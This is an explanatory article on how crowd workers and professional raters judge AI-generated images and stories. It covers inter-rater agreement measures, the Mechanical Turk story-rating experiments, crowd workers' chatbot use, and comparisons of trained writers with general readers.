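# Professional artists or crowd workers as judges of AI-generated images and other creative work

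## What human judges measure when there is no right answer

Human evaluation means having people judge the output of AI systems, usually to compare one system with another. Researchers depend on it most for generated images, stories and other creative work, where a computer cannot simply mark the output right or wrong. The judges may be crowd workers, paid a few cents per item through an online platform, or professional raters, who do the kind of work in question for a living. The choice affects the cost of a study and sometimes its result. Researchers have not always taken much care over human evaluation. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers on systems that turn text into images. Of these, 17 used no human judges, and none of the other 20 reported how far the judges agreed with each other.

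### Pictures without an answer key

Some prompts have right answers. If the prompt is "three red apples on a plate", anyone can count the apples. A metaphor such as "My bedroom is a pig sty" is harder to check. In *I Spy a Metaphor*, Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues (2023) gave that sentence to the image generator DALL·E 2 and got mostly pink bedrooms with hardly any mess, some with a toy pig in a corner. They then tried a fuller description, written by a language model, of a pig rooting about in a room full of clothes and garbage. An illustrator might instead leave out the pig and bury the bed in laundry, or put muddy trotter prints on a clean duvet. Several of these pictures would get the meaning across. Output is open-ended when, as here, many results are acceptable and there is no answer key.

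Specialists disagree about whether an image based on a metaphor should show the thing used for comparison. Chakrabarty and colleagues had experts discard pictures that lacked the objects in the metaphor. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) applies nearly the opposite rule to figurative prompts. Under its rule, the thing used for comparison should shape how the subject looks but should not appear as a separate object. If an island has the shape of a fat dragon, the picture should contain an island and no dragon. A pig on the bedroom floor would therefore be correct under the first rule and an error under the second. Both rules are reasonable, because Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted visual metaphors of the sort that advertisers use, while Ma, Yang and Chen had in mind illustrations for passages of prose.

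Automatic scores do not settle such questions. The most common one for image generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), converts every image in a large real set and a large generated set into a list of numbers, then compares the mean and spread of the two sets. It therefore cannot rate a single image, and the calculation does not use the prompt. Even for whole sets, FID is no longer a good guide to quality. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a held-out set of real photographs scores 1.68, where lower is better, while many recent generators score around 1.5 or below, even though their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) offers one reason, which is that two visibly different sets of points have a distance of zero if their means and covariances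 match.

CLIPScore does take the prompt into account. It measures how close an image and a text are in the internal representation of CLIP, a model that handles both. But it can correlate very poorly with human judgement. For *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of how well 500 images reflected the sentences they were based on, all of which contained similes. They found essentially no correlation between these ratings and CLIPScore (−0.04). On plainer sentences, *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.17 with expert ratings.

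Newer checks do better, but only after someone has decided what to check. Ma and colleagues tried a method in which an AI model turns the prompt into questions about what the picture should contain. The method gave full marks to 168 of 200 images and missed the fault the team was studying. The team also wrote questions based on its own rule, and people checked the wording. On 30 images, an AI judge's scores on those questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the average scores of 12 people.

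### Crowd workers and hired professionals

For two decades, Amazon Mechanical Turk was the best-known place to find crowd workers. Its *FAQs* describe it as a marketplace for virtual tasks that require human intelligence. An employer, or "requester", posts a batch of small tasks, workers choose which ones to do, and the requester approves or rejects their work. Kauffman, who once relied on the platform as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that more than 500,000 people had signed up at one time and that the work was typically underpaid. Amazon announced that the platform would close permanently on 30 September 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). Other platforms, such as Prolific, also supply paid participants for short online tasks.

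In the main experiment by Otani and colleagues, workers saw a caption and a picture and rated, on five-point scales, how real the picture looked and how well it matched the caption. The pictures for the 1,000 captions came from four image generators and a collection of real photographs. Three workers rated each picture, for a total of 15,000 ratings. The 148 workers finished the job in 30 hours, at a median of 18 seconds per item. Pay was $0.05 per item, or about $750 in total, not including any platform fees.

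Several workers rate each picture because a single rating is unreliable. The same team collected 60 ratings for each of a small set of real and generated pictures, then drew random samples of those ratings. In samples with only a few ratings per picture, the generated images sometimes scored higher than the real photographs on how well they matched the caption, even though the real photographs scored higher in the full set.

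Requesters also screen workers, often by approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters accepted. Otani and colleagues tried several filters, including a minimum of 5,000 completed tasks with at least 99% approved. Such a record is some evidence of diligence but not of skill at judging images, since a worker can build it up entirely on surveys and content moderation.

Hiring a professional is more like commissioning a piece of work. The researcher looks at the person's past work in the field, agrees a fee for the whole job and can explain the task in conversation. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not trust crowd workers with open-ended tasks, even after training, and hired three professional artists through Upwork, a freelance marketplace.

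Each judge also has less influence in a large crowd than on a small panel of artists. Otani and colleagues allowed no worker to rate more than 250 items, so no one person could supply more than about 1.7% of the ratings. If three artists judge everything, each supplies a third. One careless crowd worker therefore does little harm to the total, but one artist's dislike of, say, glossy digital rendering will affect scores throughout the study.

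### Reliability and validity

When a task has an answer key, researchers can test raters by mixing in items whose answers are known. Open-ended output offers few such items, so researchers tend to check whether raters agree instead. Agreement is a measure of reliability, which is how consistent ratings are across raters, days or repeated trials. Validity is how well the ratings measure the quality the study set out to measure. A study can have high reliability and low validity, or the reverse.

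Suppose three people have to choose the picture that best expresses "My bedroom is a pig sty", and all three, working quickly, choose the one with the biggest pig. They agree perfectly, but if the researcher wanted to know which picture conveys squalor, their answers are wrong, and further agreement would not correct them.

Wang and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. Three graduate students with training in linguistics or a related field judged pictures made from similes such as "bread as hard as stone". One question was whether the picture clearly showed the object of comparison, in this case the stone. The average rank correlation between pairs of raters on this question was 0.905. The image generator Qwen-Image scored highest of five systems, at 3.96 out of 5. But the same students gave it the lowest score, 2.85, for how well the picture reflected the whole sentence. Wang and colleagues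 kept the two questions separate. A researcher who used the first as a stand-in for the second would have ranked Qwen-Image first instead of last, even though the students agreed closely and made no mistake.

Three experienced illustrators might judge the same bedroom pictures differently. One prefers the pig among the dirty clothes because the joke is immediate. Another finds that too literal and picks the bed under its heap of laundry. The third likes the trotter prints because the viewer has to do a little work to understand them. Each choice is defensible, but a measure of agreement would be near zero. The low figure might mean that "best expresses the metaphor" was too vague a question, or that the illustrators' tastes really differ, which an average score would hide. It would not show that they are bad judges of pictures. To tell these cases apart, the researcher needs the raters' reasons,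 or a second round of judgements to see whether each illustrator keeps the same preference.

Disagreement still matters when there is no right answer, because a rater's scores can't measure anything if they change at random from one day to the next. Researchers therefore report agreement, but the raw percentage is a poor measure of it.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose two raters each mark the same 100 generated images "accept" or "reject". Each rejects 10, and they have 4 rejections in common.

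| | Rater B rejects | Rater B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A rejects | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Rater A accepts | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 88 of the 100 images, with 4 rejected by both and 84 accepted by both. Most of that agreement could arise by chance, because each judge accepts most images. If each rejected 10 images at random, the chance that both reject a given image would be 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, and the chance that both accept it would be 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so they would agree on about 82 images.

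Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually filled:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The modest value reflects how rarely the raters rejected the same image. In the table, at least one rater rejected 16 images, but both rejected only 4 of those. If each rater had rejected the same number of images but none in common, they would still have agreed on 80 images, and kappa would have been about −0.11.

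Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the raters had each rejected 50 images and again agreed on 88, chance agreement would be only 0.50 and kappa would be 0.76. So two studies with the same percentage of agreement can have very different kappas, and readers need the rejection rates to compare them.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who sort items into categories. Many studies have three or more raters, gaps where somebody skipped an item, and scales that run from bad to good. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out a measure that copes with all of these. It starts from disagreement:

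α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is how often two raters differ on the same item, counted over every pair of raters. The expected disagreement is how often two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. In the example of the 100 images, the observed disagreement is 0.12 and the expected is about 0.181, so alpha is about 0.34. Alpha is slightly higher than kappa here because Krippendorff's formula includes a correction for small samples.

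On an ordered scale, alpha also accounts for how far apart two ratings are. The basic form of kappa does not, so it treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. In Krippendorff's example, which has four raters, twelve items and seven missing ratings, alpha rises from 0.743 to 0.815 when the five possible values are treated as ranks rather than unordered categories, because most of the mismatches are between neighbouring values. When raters rank several pictures, researchers may instead use Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair.

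Social scientists commonly look for an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. Ratings of generated images often fall well short of these conventional cut-offs. In pilot tests by Otani and colleagues, workers screened only for age and approval record reached an alpha of 0.11 when rating how real the pictures looked. Workers with Amazon's "Masters" badge for good performance reached 0.53.

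The wording of the question also made a difference. Alpha for realism was 0.18 when the team asked a general question about quality with ordinary scale labels, and 0.39 when it asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real and gave each point on the scale a specific description. In the main experiment, which used captions of everyday photographs, alpha was 0.41 for realism and 0.48 for the match with the caption. On DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts with rare words and misspellings, alpha fell to 0.13 for realism and 0.19 for the match.

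## How crowd ratings of creative work go wrong

Chakrabarty and colleagues hired artists because they did not trust crowd workers with open-ended tasks. The best-known evidence for that distrust is in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021), which tested ratings of stories rather than images. The team first read 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge generated stories, puns, metaphors and other open-ended writing. Most of the papers left out details needed to repeat the work. The workers' required qualifications were missing from 32 papers, their pay from 35, and the number of raters from 14. In the most common design, which Karpinska and colleagues then tested, three workers rated each text on a five-point scale, usually with labels only at the two ends.

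### Two hundred prompts and two sets of stories

The prompts came from a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and other users write them up. In one, ten legendary dentists review every toothpaste, and nine of them are hunting the tenth, who is the reader. The team drew 200 prompts at random. For each, they had a story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that they had trained further on stories from the same forum. They cut every story to 150 words or fewer.

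Workers scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence (how well the sentences fit together), relevance to the prompt and likability. Three workers rated each story, at $0.20 per story, giving 600 scores on each scale in each experiment. Nobody could take part in more than one experiment, so the workers changed whenever the conditions did.

GPT-2 wrote fairly clean sentences but often strayed from the prompt. Sensible raters should therefore score the human stories higher on average, so the team had an expected result to check the ratings against.

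### Filters, days and reading time

The first four experiments used only the human stories, and the team tightened the requirements for workers each time. With no requirements, the average ratings were 4.05 for grammar, 3.92 for coherence, 3.66 for relevance and 3.64 for likability. When the team required an approval rate above 90%, and then also at least 1,000 approved tasks, every average stayed within 0.15 of those figures. Agreement (alpha) stayed below 0.2 on every scale. It improved only when the team also restricted the task to workers in English-speaking countries, and even then the highest alpha was 0.27, for relevance.

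They ran this strictest version on two more days, with new workers each time. On the second day, alpha was between −0.04 and 0.02, so the workers agreed about as often as they would have by chance. On the third day agreement recovered, but the average relevance rating fell to 3.46, from 3.71 on both earlier days. The stories, instructions, pay and time of day were the same. A researcher who tested two story generators on different days could easily mistake a difference of that size for a difference in quality.

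Part of the problem was that crowd workers rated stories too quickly. Amazon's records overstated the time they spent, because many workers accepted several tasks at once and the clock ran on all of them. According to those records, one worker spent an average of 360 seconds per story. Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions and found an average of 22 seconds and a median of 13. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 150-word story takes about 37 seconds to read, before any scoring.

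The team then removed all ratings from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds. This excluded about 42% of the ratings on average, ranging from 20% to 72% across experiments. On the bad second day, it raised the average coherence rating from 3.92 to 4.33. Stricter entry requirements hardly helped. When workers needed an approval rate of at least 99% and 10,000 approved tasks, 35% of the ratings still came from workers below the 40-second cutoff. Requesters seldom reject work, so approval rates do little to separate careful workers from careless ones. By one estimate the team cites, 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or more.

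A handful of workers also covered more than half of the stories, while most rated one or two. Otani and colleagues later guarded against this in their image study by limiting how many items each worker could rate.

### One story at a time, or two together

In the next experiment, workers saw only the GPT-2 stories, and in another they saw both stories for each prompt on the same page. The table gives the average scores from the workers and from three English teachers, with alpha in brackets.

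| Judges and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, human stories, day 1 | 4.00 (0.21) | 4.11 (0.14) | 3.71 (0.27) | 3.37 (0.11) |
| Crowd, human stories, day 2 | 3.86 (−0.03) | 3.92 (−0.03) | 3.71 (0.02) | 3.73 (−0.04) |
| Crowd, human stories, day 3 | 3.98 (0.18) | 4.05 (0.13) | 3.46 (0.26) | 3.42 (0.07) |
| Crowd, GPT-2 stories alone | 3.94 (0.11) | 3.82 (0.05) | 3.44 (0.10) | 3.42 (0.02) |
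| Crowd, human stories, side by side | 3.83 (0.13) | 3.83 (0.07) | 3.49 (0.20) | 3.48 (0.03) |
| Crowd, GPT-2 stories, side by side | 3.82 (0.10) | 3.39 (0.04) | 2.70 (0.06) | 2.99 (−0.04) |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 (0.19) | 4.38 (0.14) | 3.82 (0.25) | 3.69 (−0.01) |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 (0.00) | 3.73 (0.17) | 2.54 (0.54) | 2.96 (−0.07) |

When workers saw one kind of story at a time, they rated the GPT-2 stories about as highly as the human ones. Karpinska and colleagues conclude that the workers failed to tell the two apart, which is slightly too strong. Each day, the human stories scored higher by a statistically significant margin on at least one scale: coherence and relevance on the first day, relevance and likability on the second, and coherence alone on the third. Researchers who used only one day's ratings would therefore have drawn different conclusions about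 GPT-2's weaknesses depending on the day. Even these differences are less certain than the tests suggest, because the tests treated all 600 scores as independent when many came from the same few people.

When workers saw the two stories side by side, they rated the human ones higher by 0.44 on coherence, 0.79 on relevance and 0.49 on likability. Most of the change was in the scores for GPT-2, whose average for relevance fell from 3.44 to 2.70. The team attributes this to workers becoming generous when they see only muddled stories and giving the less muddled ones a 4. A human story on the same page shows them what a 4 might look like. The layout may also have encouraged workers to look for a difference. Either way, the result came from ordinary Mechanical Turk workers, with no change in who could take part.

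Agreement between the workers hardly improved, with alpha for the GPT-2 stories still between −0.04 and 0.10. An average over 600 scores can be fairly steady even when the individual scores are erratic, because much of the error cancels out. So ratings like these may be good enough to compare two systems but useless for finding the best story.

### The English teachers

Karpinska and colleagues recruited three English teachers through their own contacts, each with a degree or certificate in teaching English to speakers of other languages. The teachers scored the 200 human stories first and the 200 GPT-2 stories a week later, on the same form as the crowd workers. Nobody told them that a machine had written the second set. They rated the human stories higher by 0.65 points on coherence, 1.28 on relevance and 0.73 on likability. Like the crowd workers, they saw almost no difference in grammar.

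The teachers differed less from the crowd than the paper's discussion suggests, because the discussion compares the teachers' scores for GPT-2 stories with the crowd's scores for human stories. For the same GPT-2 stories, the teachers' scores were lower than the crowd's by 0.90 on relevance and 0.46 on likability, but by only 0.09 on coherence. The teachers rated human stories clearly more coherent than GPT-2 stories largely because they scored the human stories higher than the crowd did.

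The teachers didn't agree with each other much either. On the human stories, their alphas were no higher than the crowd workers' on the first day. Their only fairly high alpha was 0.54, for the relevance of GPT-2 stories, which they described as the easiest thing to judge.

Alpha understates how much the teachers agreed. All three teachers gave the same grammar score to 35.5% of the human-written stories, while three crowd workers did so for only 15.5%, yet alpha was about 0.2 for both groups. The teachers mostly gave scores near the top of the scale, so alpha discounts much of their agreement, as it does with two raters who accept nearly every image.

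Interviews brought out some reasons for the disagreement. The teachers found coherence hard to rate in the GPT-2 stories because they kept trying to work out what the writer had meant. Their average time per story rose from 69.8 seconds to 87.3. The crowd went the other way, from 135.3 seconds on the first day of human stories to 91.5 on the GPT-2 stories. (These crowd averages are longer than the teachers' because a few long pauses can outweigh a great many 13-second judgements.)

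Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 cases where they had disagreed most, leaving out likability as too subjective. In about 20% of the cases, the original disagreement was a simple lapse. Other disagreements came from missing background knowledge, or from different rules, such as whether slang that suits the story counts as bad grammar. They eventually agreed on about 80% of the cases. Some of that agreement may be politeness, since they were no longer judging independently, but a researcher learns far more from such a conversation than from a low alpha.

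### Expertise or practice

The experiment cannot establish that training makes teachers better judges of stories, because the teachers differed from the crowd in other ways too. The same three teachers scored both sets of stories. A strict teacher was presumably strict with both, so the strictness mostly cancelled out when the team compared the averages. In the crowd experiments, a difference between two averages could come from the stories or from the workers.

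The teachers also had far more practice than the crowd workers. They reported needing 10 to 20 stories to settle on what each score meant, and they had read 200 by the time they reached the first story by GPT-2. Most crowd workers stopped after one or two stories. Someone who agrees to a whole job for a researcher they know may also take more care than a stranger paid by the item.

Karpinska and colleagues removed the personal connection by hiring three more certified teachers through Upwork. These teachers also rated the human stories higher for coherence (4.55 against 3.99), relevance and likability. But they too rated all 400 stories, human ones first, so the effect of expertise still can't be separated from the effect of practice.

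Reading order may also have mattered, since teachers who had just read 200 human stories might have found the GPT-2 stories worse by contrast. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, hired three certified teachers on Upwork for a similar test with 200 prompts from the same forum. These teachers read the GPT-2 stories first, then the human ones without a break. When reviewers of the paper asked why the two kinds were not mixed, Chiang and Lee hired three different teachers and gave them all 400 stories in random order. The table shows how far ahead the human stories were in each design.

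| Design | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one kind of story per worker | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| Crowd, side by side | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Teachers, human stories first | −0.06 | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories first | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| Teachers, mixed order | 0.01 | 0.86 | 1.34 | 0.57 |

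Except in grammar, the gap persists whatever order the stories are read in, so reading the human stories first did not cause it. The gap is also larger for the teachers than for the crowd, even when crowd workers saw both stories side by side. Since those workers could compare the stories directly, this remaining difference is the best evidence in these experiments that the teachers brought something extra, though that might just be practice. Testing this would require paying three people with no teaching background the same fee to read all 400 stories in mixed order, which neither team did.

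The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because the teachers' scores support the assumption that the human stories were better, and that assumption makes the teachers look like good judges. This hardly matters for relevance, which is often obvious. One page of Chiang and Lee's rating form, for example, pairs a prompt about the last person on Earth playing Pokémon Go with a story about a five-legged wooden creature. It matters more for likability. Among the teachers who read the GPT-2 stories first, alpha for the likability of those stories was −0.21, so they disagreed more than chance would predict. An average based on such scores is a poor basis for concluding that a crowd judges badly. Current language models can also stay on topic for 150 words, so a researcher can no longer assume that the human story is better.

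### What the ratings cost

Karpinska and colleagues put the cost of getting three ratings for each of 200 stories at $144 with crowd workers, $187.50 with the teachers they knew and $262.50 with the teachers from Upwork. The crowd figure covers 600 ratings at $0.20 each, plus a 20% platform fee.

But the crowd figure includes the ratings that came in too fast. If a researcher throws out 42% of them and pays for replacements that fail at the same rate, 200 properly read stories cost about $248, close to the price of the Upwork teachers. None of these figures covers the researchers' own time. Using teachers probably takes more of it, because somebody has to find them, brief them and wait. Prices for experts also vary. Chiang and Lee paid each of their teachers $140 per 200 stories, or $420 for a panel of three.

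### What untrained readers notice

Scores alone don't show what a crowd worker based them on. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked workers for their reasons. Each of 780 Mechanical Turk workers read five stories, local news articles or recipes and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. The human writing was mixed with passages from GPT-2 for some workers and from GPT-3, its much larger successor, for others.

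Crowd workers who judged whether a person or a machine had written a text were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. For stories, accuracy fell from 62% to 48%. Workers in the GPT-3 groups still chose "definitely" human or "definitely" machine for about half their answers. Alpha, which measures how much the workers agreed with each other beyond chance, was close to zero.

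The team then sorted the reasons workers gave in 150 responses about human and GPT-3 passages. Of these reasons, 47% were about form, such as spelling, punctuation and tone, and only 25% were about content. Workers used the same features to argue for opposite answers. In one GPT-3 story, a pirate would rather be at home with his wife and son than at sea, and one worker thought no machine would understand that detail. Others expected a machine to make basic grammatical mistakes, which GPT-3 seldom made.

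Clark and colleagues tested whether people could tell who wrote a passage, which is different from judging its quality. A reader can find a story dull without knowing who wrote it. The study included no experts, so it isn't clear that experts would have done much better on passages of about 100 words. The raters' reasons are more useful than their accuracy figures, because they suggest that people who work quickly, with little guidance, judge the surface first. That is a serious weakness when the systems being compared all produce polished work.

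Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of short training on 1,170 new workers, using GPT-3 passages. One group read extra instructions about what to look for. Another did three practice passages and saw the right answer with an explanation each time. The last group practised on pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by a machine. Accuracy rose to 52%, 55% and 53%, respectively. Only the second group's gain was significant overall, and it was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Alpha never rose above 0.11.

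A few minutes of training with practice passages changed what these workers paid attention to. In a sample of their responses, the share of points about content doubled to 50%, and the share about form fell to about a third. They also became more likely to suspect that a machine had written a passage. Although content was the right thing to focus on, the training did not make them much better at the task.

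The team also planned a condition in which workers would rewrite passages to make them more human-like, but dropped it because fewer than 30% of the workers stayed with the task and the team had to reject more than half of the work. Researchers who pay crowd rates and want judges to explain how to repair a picture, as well as score it, are likely to have the same problem.

### Chatbots and careless clicking

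All these crowd experiments predate ChatGPT. Workers can now have a chatbot do the task for them, and recent estimates of how many do so vary widely.

For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025, with about 50 people on each. All participants had approval rates above 98%. The researchers recorded copying and pasting, and flagged anyone who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every written answer, or admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Two in five of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

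Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, found much less AI use. Workers on a research platform donated their ChatGPT histories, which the research team matched to 712,930 submissions across more than 127,000 studies. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over more than three years. Although 68% of the workers observed had used it at least once, 5% of workers were responsible for 64% of the assisted submissions. Requesters nearly always paid for assisted work, even when their instructions had forbidden AI.

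These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things and, more importantly, used different platforms. Xu and Malkin counted people who appeared to use a chatbot for at least one written answer, but couldn't confirm it. Guntuku counted submissions and had direct evidence, but only from people willing to share their histories, and would have missed help from other chatbots. A comparison of several platforms, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, also found the problem concentrated on Mechanical Turk, where 16% of the data appeared to come from chatbots, with very little sign of AI agents on nearly all the others. Even that 16% probably came from older scripted bots, because the answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. The worst figures cast doubt on results that researchers collected on Mechanical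 Turk in its last years, but new studies can't use the platform, which was due to close in September 2026.

Crowd workers can use AI to choose ratings as well as to write answers. In Guntuku's data, half of the assisted submissions involved answers from a fixed set of options, which the platform's AI detector did not cover. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had crowdsourced free text reported seeing chatbot-written answers. The clue they mentioned most was writing style, which can't help identify AI-assisted ratings.

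Removing the fastest workers, as Karpinska and colleagues did, is not enough to screen out people who use chatbots either. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with about 6 for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. Only 67.4% of the suspected users correctly answered a multiple-choice question that checked whether they had understood a paragraph, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though leading chatbots answered it correctly when the researchers tried them. Xu and Malkin suspect that some of these people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest at random. If so, carelessness would have harmed a study of ratings on Mechanical Turk more than AI use.

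A crowd worker can give a chatbot a screenshot of a picture and ask for its rating. If many did this, the "human" scores would partly reflect an AI model's preferences. That would be a particular problem for researchers who use human scores to check whether an AI judge agrees with people, because the judge might be agreeing with another AI.

### From stories to pictures

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text, and the strongest part comes from short English stories by a language model now long out of date. Researchers who study image generators could have gathered comparable evidence, but for years they recorded too little. The papers in the survey by Otani and colleagues left out other details besides the agreement between judges. Only four of the 20 that used human judges gave the number of ratings per image, and many tested fewer than 100 images per generator. Readers therefore can't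 tell whether a winning generator made better pictures or happened to get more favorable workers, though the omissions don't show that the ratings were bad.

Otani and colleagues' own experiments are more encouraging than the story experiments. In the main one, workers could tell real photographs from generated images even though they saw only one picture at a time. On average, they rated the photographs 4.49 out of 5 for realism and images from the best generator, Stable Diffusion, 3.09.

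The choice of workers still changed the size of the gap. In an earlier pilot, workers screened only by age and approval record scored the real photographs 0.97 higher than the Stable Diffusion images, while workers with Amazon's "Masters" badge scored them 1.93 higher. The first group took a median of 12 seconds per item and the second took 25. Both groups rated the photographs higher, but if the two kinds of picture had been closer in quality, the first group's noisier ratings might have hidden the difference. Today's generators are much closer to photographs, and to each other, than the 2022 models in that experiment.

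But those workers were answering fairly closed questions. Most people have seen enough photographs to notice a hand with six fingers, and a caption such as "a person reading a paper on a park bench" is easy to check against a picture. Otani and colleagues point out that artwork may need other criteria, such as aesthetics and likability. The story raters, including the teachers, agreed least on likability, so crowd workers who rate illustrations instead of photographs may run into the same problems as in the story experiments.

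Some of the causes should carry over to images better than others. Payment per item rewards speed whatever the item is. Workers who see only one generator's pictures have as little to compare them with as the workers who saw only GPT-2 stories. The reading-time test is harder to apply to images, because nobody knows how long a careful look at a picture should take. Five seconds may be enough to decide whether an image is attractive, but it is probably not enough to notice that the shadows fall in two directions or to work out why the scene contains something unexpected.

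Crowd workers might judge pictures even more superficially than text. If hurried readers go by spelling and tone, hurried viewers may go by finish, and favour the glossiest picture of a bedroom that was meant to look squalid, even when nothing in it does. This is a guess by analogy, since Clark and colleagues tested only text. Whether quick judgements are a problem also depends on the purpose of the study. Someone choosing a picture for a street poster may want the judgement a person makes in five seconds.

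## Deciding whose judgement the study needs

Whose judgement matters depends on what the pictures are for. A book illustration, unlike a street poster, needs an art director's approval. When professionals and the public disagree about the same pictures, a researcher can't assume that the professionals are right, because the public may want something different even if it has missed nothing.

Suppose most viewers choose a generated picture of a messy bedroom that illustrators rejected because its shadows fall in two directions. The researcher could point out the shadows and ask the viewers again. If they change their minds, they had missed the fault, and the study needs raters who would have noticed it, or the same raters with more time and clearer instructions. If they still like the picture best, they know about the fault and don't mind it. More observant raters won't resolve that disagreement,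 so the researcher has to decide whom the picture is for.

Few studies go back and ask, so a preference on its own rarely shows which explanation is correct. Some studies do leave clues.

### Trained writers and general readers

The most detailed comparison of the two kinds of judge concerns prose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers and three AI models to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts in creative writing at a leading American university. The writers and the models received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the new passage should contain. The team also fine-tuned one of the models,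 GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time.

Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written one when judging quality, and the one closer to the author's original, which they were also shown, when judging style. The 28 writers also served as judges, three to a pair, but never judged their own work. The other judges were 516 general readers from Prolific, 19 or 21 to a pair. These readers all had college degrees and came from the United States or Britain.

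| AI version and question | Writers: odds ratio | Writers: chose AI | Writers: kappa | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: chose AI | General readers: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

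An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI passages. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Since readers had to choose one or the other, this squares the ordinary odds and makes the preference look stronger than it was. A ratio of 8.16 means that the writers chose the AI passage 74% of the time, or nearly three times as often as the human one. The percentages for the prompted models are converted from the odds ratios in the same way. The paper describes the writers' original preference for human work as six- to eight-fold, but they chose the human passage only about two and a half to three times as often as the AI one.

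When judging quality, the writers clearly preferred the human passages to those from the prompted models, while the general readers leaned towards the AI ones. A researcher who had asked only one group would have missed this disagreement. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI passages, the general readers by a wider margin, so the writers' earlier preference for human work was not fixed.

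### A shared preference with little agreement

The general readers' kappas are very low, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss their answers as noise. Kappa measures only whether readers agree about which pairs the AI wins, not how often they choose it overall. Like the average scores in the story experiments, an overall preference can be clear even when individual judges disagree.

If every general reader had a 57% chance of choosing the AI passage, whatever the pair, two readers would agree on about 51% of the pairs (0.57² + 0.43²). That is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa would be zero. But the general readers made 2,850 judgements about the quality of the prompted passages, and that many would still show a clear preference for the AI. The team's 95% confidence interval, which allows for the same person judging several pairs, corresponds to readers choosing the AI passage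 about 55% to 59% of the time.

Careless clicking can't easily explain that result. The team randomised which passage appeared on the left, so random clicks would have pulled the AI's share towards 50%. The general readers' choices also depended on what they read. On style, they split almost evenly when the AI was only prompted, but chose the fine-tuned AI 80% of the time.

Low agreement can also reflect real differences in taste, as it might among the three illustrators judging the bedroom pictures. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* separates the taste a person shares with others from the taste particular to that person.

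The writers' results show the reverse pattern. When judging quality, they preferred the fine-tuned AI passages only 58% of the time, but their kappa was 0.67, so they largely agreed about which AI passages were better than the human ones and which were worse. Three trained writers would therefore be more useful than a large group of general readers for picking out the best passages.

### Missing the point or wanting something else

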